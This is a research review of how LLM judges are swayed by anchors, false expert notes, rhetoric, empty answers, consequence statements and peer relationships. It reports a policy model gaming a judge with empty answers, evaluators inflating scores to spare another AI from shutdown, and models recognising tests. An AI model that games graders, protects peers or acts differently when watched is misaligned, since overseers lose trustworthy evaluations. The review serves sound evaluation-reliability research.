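In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, eight judges scored 20 fixed texts with and without an added note. The note called the text a revision and gave an attempt number and a random failing score from an earlier round. With the note, scores fell measurably for seven of the eight judges. The average drop was 0.71 points out of 5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1. The experiment can't separate the effect of the earlier score from that of the attempt number.

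On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 gave the text a 5 with 93% probability when it saw no earlier score, and almost always a 4 when it saw one, whatever its value. If it had treated the earlier score as evidence, a 1.0 should have lowered its rating more than a 3.9. On a summarisation task, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new one by about 0.27.

The researchers also had GPT-4.1 sort marketing messages, which people had already labelled, into three compliance classes. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of the messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 22% of these errors when the prompt left out the old label and 11% when the prompt included it. For another 219 messages, which the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers put a wrong label in the prompt, and accuracy fell from 76% to 68%. Of the 167 verdicts that were right without the label, 17 changed to match the wrong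 label.

A warning to disregard such information prevented the loss of accuracy on these messages. It did not help on the summarisation task, where scores fell by 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it.

### Blind and informed ratings of one answer

Developers also use judges to assess groups of agents that discuss a question before one of them answers. Other opinions can affect both the answer and its rating, and *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* separates the two effects. An agent answers a question, reads the views of six invented, named people and answers again. The six all give the correct answer, all give the same wrong one, or split evenly. Judges then rate the final answer from 1 to 5, once without the six views (blind) and once with them (informed).

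Seeing other people's views changed the agent's answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a classifier estimated how strongly each final answer supported the wrong claim. The average was 14% when the agent saw no views, 9% when all six people were right, and 33% when all six were wrong.

The views also changed the ratings of identical answers, in different directions for different judges. The statistical model adds a number γ to a judge's underlying score when all six people are right and subtracts it when all six are wrong. For Mistral 7B on TruthfulQA, γ is 0.64, so the odds that it rates an answer above any given level are multiplied by e^0.64 ≈ 1.9 when all six people are right and divided by 1.9 when all six are wrong. Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini have a negative γ, and Qwen2.5 7B's is close to zero. Using Mistral as a judge that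 sees the views would therefore overstate how much wrong opinions damage an agent's answers, and using GPT-4o the same way would understate it.

The model doesn't account for whether the answer agrees with the six people, so a positive γ doesn't prove that a judge follows their opinions. A judge that did would mark down a correct answer that they wrongly contradicted, which raises γ, but it would also reward an answer that had adopted their mistake, which lowers γ.

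The four open-weight judges were unreliable even when they could not see the discussion. They agreed little with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.235, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and they gave answers known to be correct a 4 or 5 only 73.3% of the time. Adding the discussion to the prompt distorted their ratings, but adding the correct answer made them much more accurate. The 73.3% rose to 97.5%, and the gap between the average ratings of right and wrong answers grew from 1.6 to 3.3 points. These judges are small and old, so the figures may not hold for current models.

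### Notes that claim the work failed or succeeded

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether other people's opinions sway judges that can check facts themselves by running code or querying a database. It used four judges: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120b. The judges decided whether agents had completed tasks whose outcome a program could verify. Each judge assessed each piece of work three times, and the majority verdict counted. The researchers then added a sentence claiming that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite verdict, and ran the judge three more times.

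The false note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset. For Sonnet 4.6, the figure was 18% across all five datasets. The study has no control for majority verdicts that change by chance, but chance probably explains little of the 18%. If a single run gave the wrong verdict by chance 5% of the time, a majority of three would do so less than 1% of the time. Even a hedged remark from someone who had "only skimmed" the work overturned about one correct verdict in ten.

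In one case, an agent had to add 200 customer records to a database. The judge queried the database and found all 200 records, whether or not it had seen the note. Without the note, it passed the work with 99% confidence. With the note, it wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, then deferred to the expert and failed the work with 70% confidence. A panel of three models, one of them Opus 4.7 itself, classified 67% of Sonnet's overturned verdicts and 75% of Opus's as cases like this one, in which the judge reaches the right conclusion and then abandons it.

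Other verdicts changed because the judge invented a requirement or stopped checking too soon. In one case, an agent had analysed 12 made-up employees instead of the roughly 300,000 in the company's database. When the judge saw no note, it made 30 tool calls, discovered this and rated the work 25% complete. When it saw a note claiming the work was complete, it stopped after 11 calls and rated the work 95% complete.

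When they investigated for longer, the two Claude judges changed correct verdicts more often, and the two open-weight judges changed them less often. Difficult cases may both take longer and leave more room for doubt, so this doesn't prove that investigating for longer makes the Claude models easier to sway.

Brown and colleagues tested which features of a note matter by having Sonnet 4.6 mark which errors from a fixed list an agent had made. A note claiming that the errors were present raised the number of errors marked far more than a note asking the judge to check for them. The effect was largest when the claim came from a domain expert and smallest when it came from an earlier language-model judge. It weakened steadily as the wording went from "definitely" to "might". A note that named a source but made no claim had about as much effect as irrelevant text of the same length.

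A note at the start of the prompt or in the last message had about twice the effect of one in the middle of the agent's record. In four of the five datasets, false claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success did.

The judge in the database example said it was deferring, but judges do not always disclose such an influence. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), labels stating who had written an answer, or when, shifted verdicts. On factual questions, GPT-4o's verdicts shifted by 30 percentage points in favour of answers labelled 2025 over those labelled 1950. The judges' explanations never mentioned the labels, so reading a judge's explanations is not a reliable way to detect the problem.

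### Information that judges fail to use

A judge that ignored everything around the answer would resist all these influences, but it would also miss information it needs. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tested 13 judges that label users' requests safe or unsafe. On one set of 194 English requests that mention slang or events from after July 2024, adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%.

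Explanations of regional terms in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese requests brought no consistent improvement. The researchers think most of the judges could already interpret the terms. If so, the explanations gave no reason to change the verdicts, and the lack of improvement is not a sign of rigidity. Explanations of unrelated terms had little effect on accuracy in either set.

The judges changed too few of their verdicts when the researchers changed the definition of "unsafe". One new definition allowed any mention of self-harm and banned any mention of sexual content. Another banned even neutral information on sensitive subjects. On the multilingual requests, more than 15% of verdicts should have changed, but only about 5% did. More than twice as many changed when the same rules sorted requests into "class 1" and "class 2", with no mention of safety, so the judges were able to follow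 the new rules better than they did when asked what was unsafe.

Some of this resistance to new definitions may be deliberate in a judge built to block dangerous requests, since a judge that accepts any new definition is easy to misuse. But a company with its own safety policy could easily miss the problem. The judges were about as accurate with no definition as with the researchers' standard one, so a test with a conventional policy can't show whether a judge uses the policy at all.

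Judges can also disregard a reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and asked 13 judges whether other answers matched them. On science questions with randomly swapped references, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. A judge would score 50% if it rejected every answer that contradicted either the reference or its own knowledge. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Reasoning before the verdict may help, since Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell to 49% without it but only to 85% with it.

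The judges had no such trouble when the new reference matched their existing knowledge, so they could do the task. The failure matters in practice because facts change after a model's training ends, and a judge with outdated knowledge may reject a correct, recent answer even though the reference confirms it.

### When an opinion is evidence

The tool assumption, that a verdict should be the same in any two contexts, is therefore too strict. A better requirement is that the verdict should stay the same unless the context changes how likely the answer is to be good:

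J(q, a, c) = J(q, a, c′) whenever P(a is good | q, a, c) = P(a is good | q, a, c′)

Being told what an unknown slang term means can change this probability, but a note that an assistant loves pasta doesn't. A new safety policy or reference answer is part of the task q, so it should affect the verdict even if the judge disagrees with it.

Opinions are the hard case, because a competent colleague's view is evidence. *BASIL* (2025) uses Bayes' rule as the standard for how far such information should move a model:

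new odds = old odds × P(opinion | work is good) / P(opinion | work is bad)

Suppose a colleague who recognises good and bad work correctly 80% of the time reports that an agent has failed. A judge that sees this report should divide its odds that the agent succeeded by 4. If it had put the probability of success at 70%, it should lower it to 37% and change its verdict. If it had put the probability at 99% because it had checked the database, it should lower it only to 96%.

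The judge that found all 200 records lowered its probability of success from 99% to 30%, which cut the odds by a factor of 231. If its stated confidence is meaningful, only an expert who is wrong about once in 230 cases would justify this drop. The note described the expert as certain but gave no reasons or track record. A judge that took the note literally might have been right to defer, but it had direct evidence of success and only an assertion of failure.

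Several matching opinions are stronger evidence than one only if people formed them separately. If six people who are each right 70% of the time independently give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, the odds that it is correct rise by a factor of (7/3)⁶, or about 161. If five of them copied the first, the factor is only 7/3. A judge that reads a discussion between agents often can't tell whether they formed their opinions independently, and the same is true when it is told that a majority holds some view.

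Earlier verdicts on other items can also be evidence. If nine of a programmer's last ten submissions were faulty, the next one is more likely to be faulty too. But this would not explain Temkit's results, because fifty earlier judgments should then have had more influence than five, and they did not.

Making a model resist bad claims often makes it resist good ones too. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, studied models that answer questions, not judges. Each prompt included a suggested answer that differed from the model's own and was correct in half of the cases. Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% when it came from a source described as reliable. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Instructions against deferring to the user also made models less likely to accept suggestions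 from the source described as reliable.

Shapira and colleagues argue that a change of mind is justified if the available evidence supported it, whether or not the new answer is correct. By this standard, many of the corrections that Brown and colleagues observed were lucky. The expert's note always contradicted the judge, so it was right whenever the judge was wrong. Sonnet 4.6 corrected 30% of its wrong verdicts after seeing the note, but across the judges only about a third of such corrections came from better checking.

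Brown and colleagues also added a line warning the judge that stated verdicts may be unreliable. The share of correct verdicts that the note overturned fell from 18% to 5%, but the share of wrong verdicts that it corrected fell from 30% to 12%. Whether the note and the warning help therefore depends on how often the judge is right when it disagrees with the other reviewer. Applying these rates to 100 disagreements gives the following numbers of correct verdicts:

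| Judge's own verdict is right in | No note | Note | Note and warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 80 | 72 | 78 |
| 65 of 100 | 65 | 64 | 66 |
| 50 of 100 | 50 | 56 | 54 |

At these rates, hiding the other opinion works best if the judge is right in more than about 71% of disagreements, and showing it without a warning works best if the judge is right in fewer than 58%. In between, showing it with the warning works best, though the gain is small. The rates come from one judge and one kind of note, so the thresholds will differ for other judges and other kinds of note. To find them, a developer needs a sample of disagreements between the judge and the other reviewer for which the right verdict is known.

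## How persuasive or empty answers raise scores

A developer can keep an expert's note from swaying a judge by leaving it out of the prompt. But the judge has to see the answer it is grading, and whoever wrote the answer can put the same kind of claim inside it.

Persuasive or empty answers can raise scores because a judge has no separate channel for the text it assesses. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, put the instructions, the question, the answer and the reference answer in one prompt under plain-text headings. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, sent everything to most of their judges in a single user message. Only the headings and the wording indicate which part is the answer, so a sentence in the answer can influence the verdict much as a sentence from the developer would.

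### Rhetoric in wrong solutions

*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured this with up to 100 questions from each of six maths benchmarks. GPT-4o wrote a solution to each question, deliberately including an error in arithmetic, logic or notation. Fourteen judges, all now old, scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without added rhetoric that left the mathematics unchanged. The table shows the average percentage change in score for the four judges with the most detailed results.

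| Kind of rhetoric | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 72B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the judge's past verdicts | +4.9 | +2.4 | +4.0 | +1.7 |
| Effort that deserves something in return | +2.6 | +2.1 | +2.6 | +1.6 |
| Appeal to the judge's role and values | +4.6 | +1.5 | +1.1 | −0.1 |
| Approval by an expert | +4.6 | +1.4 | +0.9 | −1.0 |
| Flattery | +0.5 | +1.1 | +0.9 | −1.1 |
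| Claimed majority | +0.6 | +1.4 | −0.4 | −4.5 |
| Pity | −1.2 | +0.8 | −1.7 | −1.8 |

The paper's headline figure, a rise of up to 8%, is the largest result for any combination of judge, benchmark and rhetoric. Its averages for each kind of rhetoric, which range from 0.9% to 3.6%, include only the cases in which the score rose. Over all cases for these four judges, the average change is about 1%, or 0.04 points on the five-point scale. GPT-4o gave slightly lower scores on average. Two kinds of rhetoric raised its scores, but the others mostly lowered them.

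The judges' general leniency is a bigger problem than rhetoric. Without any rhetoric, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the faulty solutions an average of 4.1 out of 5 and GPT-4o gave them 3.0. Some of these solutions may deserve partial credit, but the gap between the two judges is far larger than any effect of rhetoric.

Larger models were not reliably more resistant to rhetoric. It raised the scores given by Llama 3.1 70B in more cases than those given by the 8B version, and the scores given by GPT-4o in more cases than those given by GPT-4o mini. In a test with Qwen2.5 14B, an instruction to ignore persuasion reduced the effect of some kinds of rhetoric but not others. Asking the same judge to reason before scoring tended to increase the effect, because its reasoning often repeated the persuasive claims.

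Hwang and colleagues also had Qwen2.5 14B compare pairs of solutions to 100 questions, with rhetoric added to one solution in each pair. That solution's win rate rose from 36% to as much as 42%. Nearly all of the gain came from comparisons that had been ties, and the other solution won about as often as before. With only 100 questions, part of a six-point change could be due to chance.

More recent judges often react against obvious attempts to influence them, such as emotional answers and invented citations, but their verdicts are less stable when someone argues with them afterwards. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, challenged the verdicts of nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on items chosen because judges were likely to be uncertain. Repeating the question or making trivial changes to the prompt altered 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the judge. A single scripted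 challenge altered 32% of GPT-5's verdicts and 7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. When another model argued against the verdict for ten turns, the judges changed 62% to 91% of their verdicts, far more often from right to wrong than the reverse. An answer can't adapt to the judge's replies as the arguing model could, so these figures probably overstate the risk from rhetoric inside an answer.

### Ordinary explanations

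An answer can be persuasive without rhetoric. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 judges that can see images. Without a reference answer, the judges decided whether answers to questions about medical images, charts and other pictures were right. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the answers, 84 right and 96 wrong, and three kinds of explanation for them: a plain justification, the step-by-step reasoning that came with the answer, and arguments based on 41 persuasion techniques.

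The judges rejected 42% of the wrong answers on average when the answers came with no explanation. They rejected 30% when the answers came with a plain justification, 29% with step-by-step reasoning and 30% with deliberate persuasion. Three language models rated how rhetorical the arguments were, and their ratings did not correlate with the drop in rejections across the 41 techniques.

An explanation has to support the particular answer to persuade judges. Judges were slightly more likely to reject an answer when it came with generic text that sounded like an explanation but had no specific content, and much more likely to reject it when it came with reasoning from another question. The generic text also gives a rough measure of how many verdicts change by chance. Of the wrong answers that judges had called "definitely incorrect", they accepted 10% when generic text was added and 36% to 39%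 when a plausible explanation was added.

### A lower bar or poorer discrimination

Judges could accept more wrong answers for two different reasons. They might have become worse at telling right from wrong, or they might require less evidence before accepting any answer. Cai and colleagues separate the two with signal detection theory, a method from research on human perception. It assumes that each answer gives the judge some amount of evidence in its favour, and that the judge accepts the answer if the evidence exceeds a threshold. The evidence varies from answer to answer but is stronger on average for right answers. If W is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and R the share of right answers that it rejects, then

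d′ = z(W) − z(R)

c = ½ [z(W) + z(R)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) ≈ 1. The measure d′ is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average evidence for right answers and for wrong ones, and a higher value means that the judge distinguishes them better. The measure c is the position of the threshold, and a lower value means that the judge accepts answers more readily.

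Plain justifications also lowered the rejection rate for right answers, from 23% to 13%. The average rejection rates give a discrimination (d′) of 0.54 without explanations and 0.61 with them, while the threshold (c) falls from −0.46 to −0.84. The researchers found the same pattern when they calculated both measures for each judge separately. The threshold fell by about 0.4 on average, and the change in discrimination was too small to distinguish from zero.

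This shift barely changed the judges' overall accuracy, which fell by less than two percentage points, because judges that accept more wrong answers also accept more right ones. But it would change a developer's estimate of how often GPT-5.4 mini is right. The model answers 47% of these questions correctly. At the average rejection rates, the judges would report 67% for the answers alone and 78% for the same answers with plain justifications.

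An explanation can be legitimate evidence, since a judge could check its claims against the image. But here the same model wrote explanations for both right and wrong answers, so the presence of an explanation doesn't indicate whether the answer is right. A judge that used the content well would get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and on average the judges did not improve.

The effect varies between judges. When judges saw explanations, rejections of wrong answers fell by about 20 points for the open-weight judges and by 4 to 13 points for four of the six proprietary ones. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected slightly more wrong answers, although explanations did mislead Luna on a second set of images. The researchers set the judges' reasoning to the lowest available level, so judges that reason at length might do better.

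Question difficulty explains only part of the effect. On 70 easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time, persuasive explanations still lowered the rate at which they rejected wrong answers from 84% to 77%. Telling judges to be conservative about accepting answers helped some of them. It raised the rejection rate for wrong answers by 23 points for Gemma 3 12B but lowered it by 1 point for InternVL3.5 8B.

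Judges that read only text can shift in either direction. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, judges assessed Qwen3-8B's answers to 500 factual questions, with or without the reasoning behind them. Only 23% of the answers were right. The paper's figures for two judges give the following values:

| Judge | Input | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
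|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Answer alone | 50% | 16% | 1.02 | −0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | Answer and reasoning | 14% | 4% | 0.65 | −1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Answer alone | 71% | 9% | 1.88 | −0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Answer and reasoning | 92% | 44% | 1.59 | +0.64 |

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Claude became a stricter judge but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its agreement with the correct labels rose from 76% to 84%, which the paper treats as a sign that strong judges can make use of reasoning. But stricter judging raises accuracy when most answers are wrong, and Claude rejected almost half of the right answers. The same shift would have lowered its accuracy on a set with mostly right answers.

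Claude's strictness also depended on which model had written the reasoning. Every judge accepted more answers when the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger model. *Variation in Verification* (2025) offers a likely reason. Weak models tend to contradict themselves, which a judge can easily notice, while a strong model's early mistake often leads to a wrong solution that is consistent and well organised.

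### Answers with no content

A judge can mark empty answers correct even when it has a reference answer to compare them with. The reference should protect the judge from persuasion, because the judge only has to check whether two answers match. Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem when one of their training runs collapsed. They were training a model with rewards from Qwen2.5-72B, which compared each answer with a reference. The model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of phrases that normally introduce a solution, with no solution after them, but the judge kept marking them correct.

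The researchers then tested ten such empty answers on five sets of maths and general reasoning questions. Some were blank or a single punctuation mark, and the others were short introductory phrases in several languages. Accepting any of them was an error, and general-purpose judges were explicitly instructed to reject incomplete solutions.

| Judge | Empty answers accepted, average | Worst combination of answer and question set |
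|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the same answers and 20,000 empty ones | 0.1% | 2.9% |

A test on ordinary answers would not have revealed the problem, because it contains no empty answers. Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with human graders on normal solutions (a kappa of 0.88). Lyu and colleagues similarly found that, of two small judges, the one more accurate on ordinary answers (98% versus 93%) accepted one kind of empty answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

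One explanation is that the judge solves the question itself and then compares its own solution, instead of the submitted answer, with the reference. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) suggests something similar for graders that see images and accept responses with no final answer. Zhao and colleagues' results fit this account. When they removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the answer and the reference, Qwen2.5-72B's average error rate fell from 88% to 0% on grade-school maths and from 79% to 3% on harder maths. It fell only from 62% to 50% on open-ended reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question to decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

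Having the judge reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts did not reliably help. It lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average error rate from 67% to 51% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 13% to 40%.

### Repaired and newer judges

Training proved more effective. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it wrong. They added these examples to an existing set of 160,000 graded answers and trained Qwen2.5-7B on them all. The resulting model, Master-RM-7B, accepted almost none of the ten empty answers, although none were in its training data. Its agreement with human graders was 0.90, compared with 0.80 for the original model, so it had not become too strict.

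The 20,000 empty answers explain only part of the improvement. An earlier model trained on the 160,000 ordinary examples alone already had an average error rate of about 1% (see the last two rows of the table). Both trained models also used a different prompt from the original, which may account for some of the improvement. The extra examples made the most difference in the worst case, where the error rate fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. *CompassVerifier* (2025) reports a smaller benefit from training on examples based on known failures, a related method that raised its judge's accuracy from 84.0% to 86.4%.

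Newer general-purpose judges do much better without such a repair. Lyu and colleagues tried 14 kinds of empty or manipulative answer, including false claims of correctness and instructions to the grader, on 471 maths problems. Qwen3.6-35B accepted essentially only one kind. Qwen3.8-27B accepted one kind on 1.5% of problems, another on 0.4% and the rest never. Zhao and colleagues tested the first of these on Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted it on 88% of problems from a standard maths benchmark. The two tests used different prompts and problems, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

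Judges with low error rates on known empty answers may still accept others. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on language-model judges, describes an automated search for short additions that make a judge accept wrong answers. The search raised error rates above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. This is an upper limit, because a model in training would be unlikely to write most of those additions by chance. More realistic additions produced error rates of 27.5% to 58% for judges based on Llama and at most 23% for those based on Qwen and Gemma.

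## Whether evaluators change when verdicts have consequences or look like a test

A developer's own instructions can also sway a verdict, for instance by mentioning what will happen to the model that wrote the answer. A judge might grade more leniently if the prompt says a low score would get that model shut down, and this kind of reaction would distort verdicts wherever the prompt mentions consequences. A judge might also grade differently if the prompt suggests that it is being tested, which would make its validation results a poor guide to its everyday work.

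### A statement about the model's fate

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three judges label 1,520 fixed answers as safe or unsafe. The answers belong to HarmBench and WildGuard, which contain harmful or manipulative requests, and to MT-Bench. Each benchmark has equal numbers of answers that are both safe and helpful, refusals, openly harmful answers, and borderline answers that a model wrote to be subtly harmful or misleading.

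Each judge labelled every answer once under each of four system prompts (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation), giving 18,240 judgments. The baseline prompt said only that the judge was a helpful assistant. The other three added that models with low scores would be retrained, that models with low scores would be shut down permanently, or that models with high scores would be deployed to millions of users. The table shows the percentage of borderline HarmBench answers that each judge called unsafe.

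| Judge | No statement | Retraining | Shutdown | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33.1 | 26.0 | 30.8 | 23.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 31.3 |

Every statement made every judge more lenient on these answers. The largest shift, from 33.1% to 23.3% (a relative drop of 30%), came from the promise of deployment, though the paper's discussion attributes it to the threat of shutdown.

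The effect is much weaker elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues report average shifts of −3.0, −2.6 and −3.0 percentage points for the three statements across HarmBench and WildGuard. The detailed results in their appendix give smaller averages, with the four kinds of answer weighted equally:

| Statement | HarmBench | WildGuard | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | −3.2 | −1.1 | −2.2 |
| Shutdown | −2.0 | −0.7 | −1.3 |
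| Deployment | −2.8 | +0.4 | −1.2 |

On MT-Bench, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3 called fewer borderline answers unsafe but called more refusals unsafe. DeepSeek-V3 labelled 55% of refusals unsafe without a statement and 66% with the threat of shutdown. Refusing an ordinary question is unhelpful but harmless, so the judges probably used "unsafe" there to mean "bad". Whatever they meant, they became harsher on refusals, which doesn't fit a general leniency towards the model under assessment.

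The paper's main significance test covers 72 combinations of two datasets (HarmBench and WildGuard), three judges, four kinds of answer and three statements. The paper reports that unsafe verdicts fell or stayed the same in 58 of them, and calculates that chance would produce at least that many less than once in a thousand times. The appendix shows 46 falls, 10 ties and 16 rises. Six of the ties involve refusals that Qwen never called unsafe to begin with, so the rate could not have fallen.

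The result would still be significant without the ties if the 72 combinations were independent, but they are not. All three statements are compared with the same baseline run. DeepSeek-R1's output was partly random (temperature 0.6), so if its baseline run happened to be strict, all three statements would appear to make it lenient. The judges were also given the same answers, so an unusual set of answers could affect them all. The falls are concentrated on HarmBench, where they occur in 30 of 36 combinations, compared with 16 of 36 on WildGuard.

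On HarmBench, the shift resembles the change of threshold that Cai and colleagues found with explanations. With the retraining statement, the three judges' average rate of unsafe verdicts fell from 36.8% to 30.5% on borderline answers and from 11.1% to 8.4% on safe, helpful ones. Their ability to tell the two groups apart (d′) barely changed, from 0.88 to 0.87. The judges raised fewer false alarms but also caught fewer borderline answers, which could make them worse as safety filters.

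### What the added text leaves open

Gupta and colleagues say their prompts differ only by a single sentence about consequences, and conclude that only this sentence can explain the shifts. But according to the appendix, each added text has two sentences under the heading "IMPORTANT CONTEXT". The shutdown version first mentions "a critical safety audit" and then gives the consequence. The mention of an audit, the capital letters or the extra length could each have changed some verdicts.

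A neutral addition, like the note about a software engineer that Lukassen and colleagues used, would help separate these explanations. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* includes an intermediate prompt that calls the text a revision but gives no earlier score. The main experiment here lacks an equivalent condition, which would announce a safety audit without saying what happens to models that do badly.

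Gupta and colleagues expected the deployment statement to make judges stricter, because an unsafe model would reach millions of people. When the judges instead became more lenient on HarmBench, the researchers suggested that any high-stakes setting triggers a habit of avoiding conflict. A judge that favoured the assessed model would produce the same pattern, since a higher score helps the model in all three cases, and so would a judge that reacted to any official-sounding text. Telling judges that low-scoring models will receive extra resources could help distinguish these explanations, because a judge that favoured the model would then have a reason to be strict.

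The researchers predicted a larger shift for permanent shutdown than for retraining, but the average shift was smaller. The results therefore don't support the idea that evaluators react more strongly to more severe consequences.

They also searched the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, the only judge with a visible chain of thought, for signs that it had taken the statements into account. They found none and concluded that the influence was invisible. But the search covered only fixed words and phrases, including "retrain", "shut down", "production", "consequence" and "i need to be careful", so it could have missed reasoning that discussed the statements in other words.

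The search may not have worked as intended, because it found no matches, even though words such as "production" and "consequence" should sometimes appear by chance in thousands of discussions of harmful requests. The paper gives the number of judgments searched as 4,560, but the appendix results for this judge add up to only about 3,460. *Comparative analysis of black box methods* also found that looking for evaluation awareness in a model's reasoning has very low sensitivity. An unmentioned influence remains plausible, since *The Silent Judge* found that judges' explanations never mentioned labels that had shifted their verdicts, but this search is weak evidence for one.

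All three judges have open weights and date from 2024 or early 2025. Later judges react differently to several other cues, so these figures can't be applied to models from late 2026. The study gives developers a reason to leave consequences out of a judge's prompt, which has no downside, but it doesn't show that judges try to protect the models they assess.

### Inflated scores for another model

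*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) reports more direct evidence from eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one scenario, the evaluator works for a fictional company and scores 20 answers by another AI agent, its "peer". According to a company document, any agent scoring below a threshold, such as 80%, will be shut down. An accurate evaluation would put the peer below the threshold. In a second version, the evaluator grades the peer's financial results from A to C. The accounts show losses, which call for a C, and a C leads to shutdown.

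The evaluator also reads a memory file about 47 rounds of cooperation games with the peer. The file gives a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. The supplement to a follow-up study, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, defines the measure of score inflation:

inflation = share of runs with an inflated score when the policy mentions shutdown − share when it does not

Like the excess, this measure subtracts a baseline, in this case to remove ordinary mistakes and general leniency. It doesn't remove every effect of the policy's wording, but comparing the trust levels helps, because the policy is the same whether or not the peer was cooperative. Success in past games doesn't affect whether an answer to a maths question is correct.

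The study found that models protected even uncooperative peers, and protected cooperative ones more. Its headline figure of up to 99% is the highest rate across several kinds of behaviour, so it is not the share of scores that evaluators inflate.

An independent replication with five of the models supports the direction of the results but not their exact size. It used 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and trust level. Evaluators again favoured their peers, and in most scenarios the effect was stronger for peers with a better history. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original researchers also got different results when they reran Gemini with the same setup, so Google may have changed the model it serves under that name.

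The replication then replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. Across four models, misconduct rates with human and AI peers did not differ significantly. This is evidence against a special loyalty among AI systems and is consistent with a broader reluctance to give verdicts that harm someone. However, there were too few runs to rule out a modest difference.

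Critics have questioned whether the scenarios produced the behaviour. Dawn Song, who led the original research, told Fortune that the prompt never mentioned protecting a peer, and that models learned about the relationship from documents they read during the task. According to AnIntent's *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For*, some critics replied that the models may have recognised a simulation. Yujin Potter, one of the researchers, answered, "We never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation".

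These positions are compatible. Nobody told the evaluator to protect its peer, but within a few steps it saw a friendly history, a failing record and a shutdown rule. Song's point addresses the objection that the behaviour was instructed, but not the objection that the setting looked artificial. A model might treat such a setting as a story about loyalty and still score ordinary work accurately. Its motive matters little to a company that relies on the scores, but the setting matters a great deal, because most graders never learn so much about the model they assess.

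### Evaluation awareness in models under test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a 2026 overview, lists training on evaluations as one cause, because models can memorise particular tests or learn the patterns that tests share. Nearly all of the research tests models on their own answers or actions, so its findings may not apply to evaluators.

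Estimates of how often models recognise a test depend heavily on the method. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But Opus 4.5 mentioned a test unprompted in 11.0% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 2.3%, so unprompted remarks alone would have suggested that awareness had declined.

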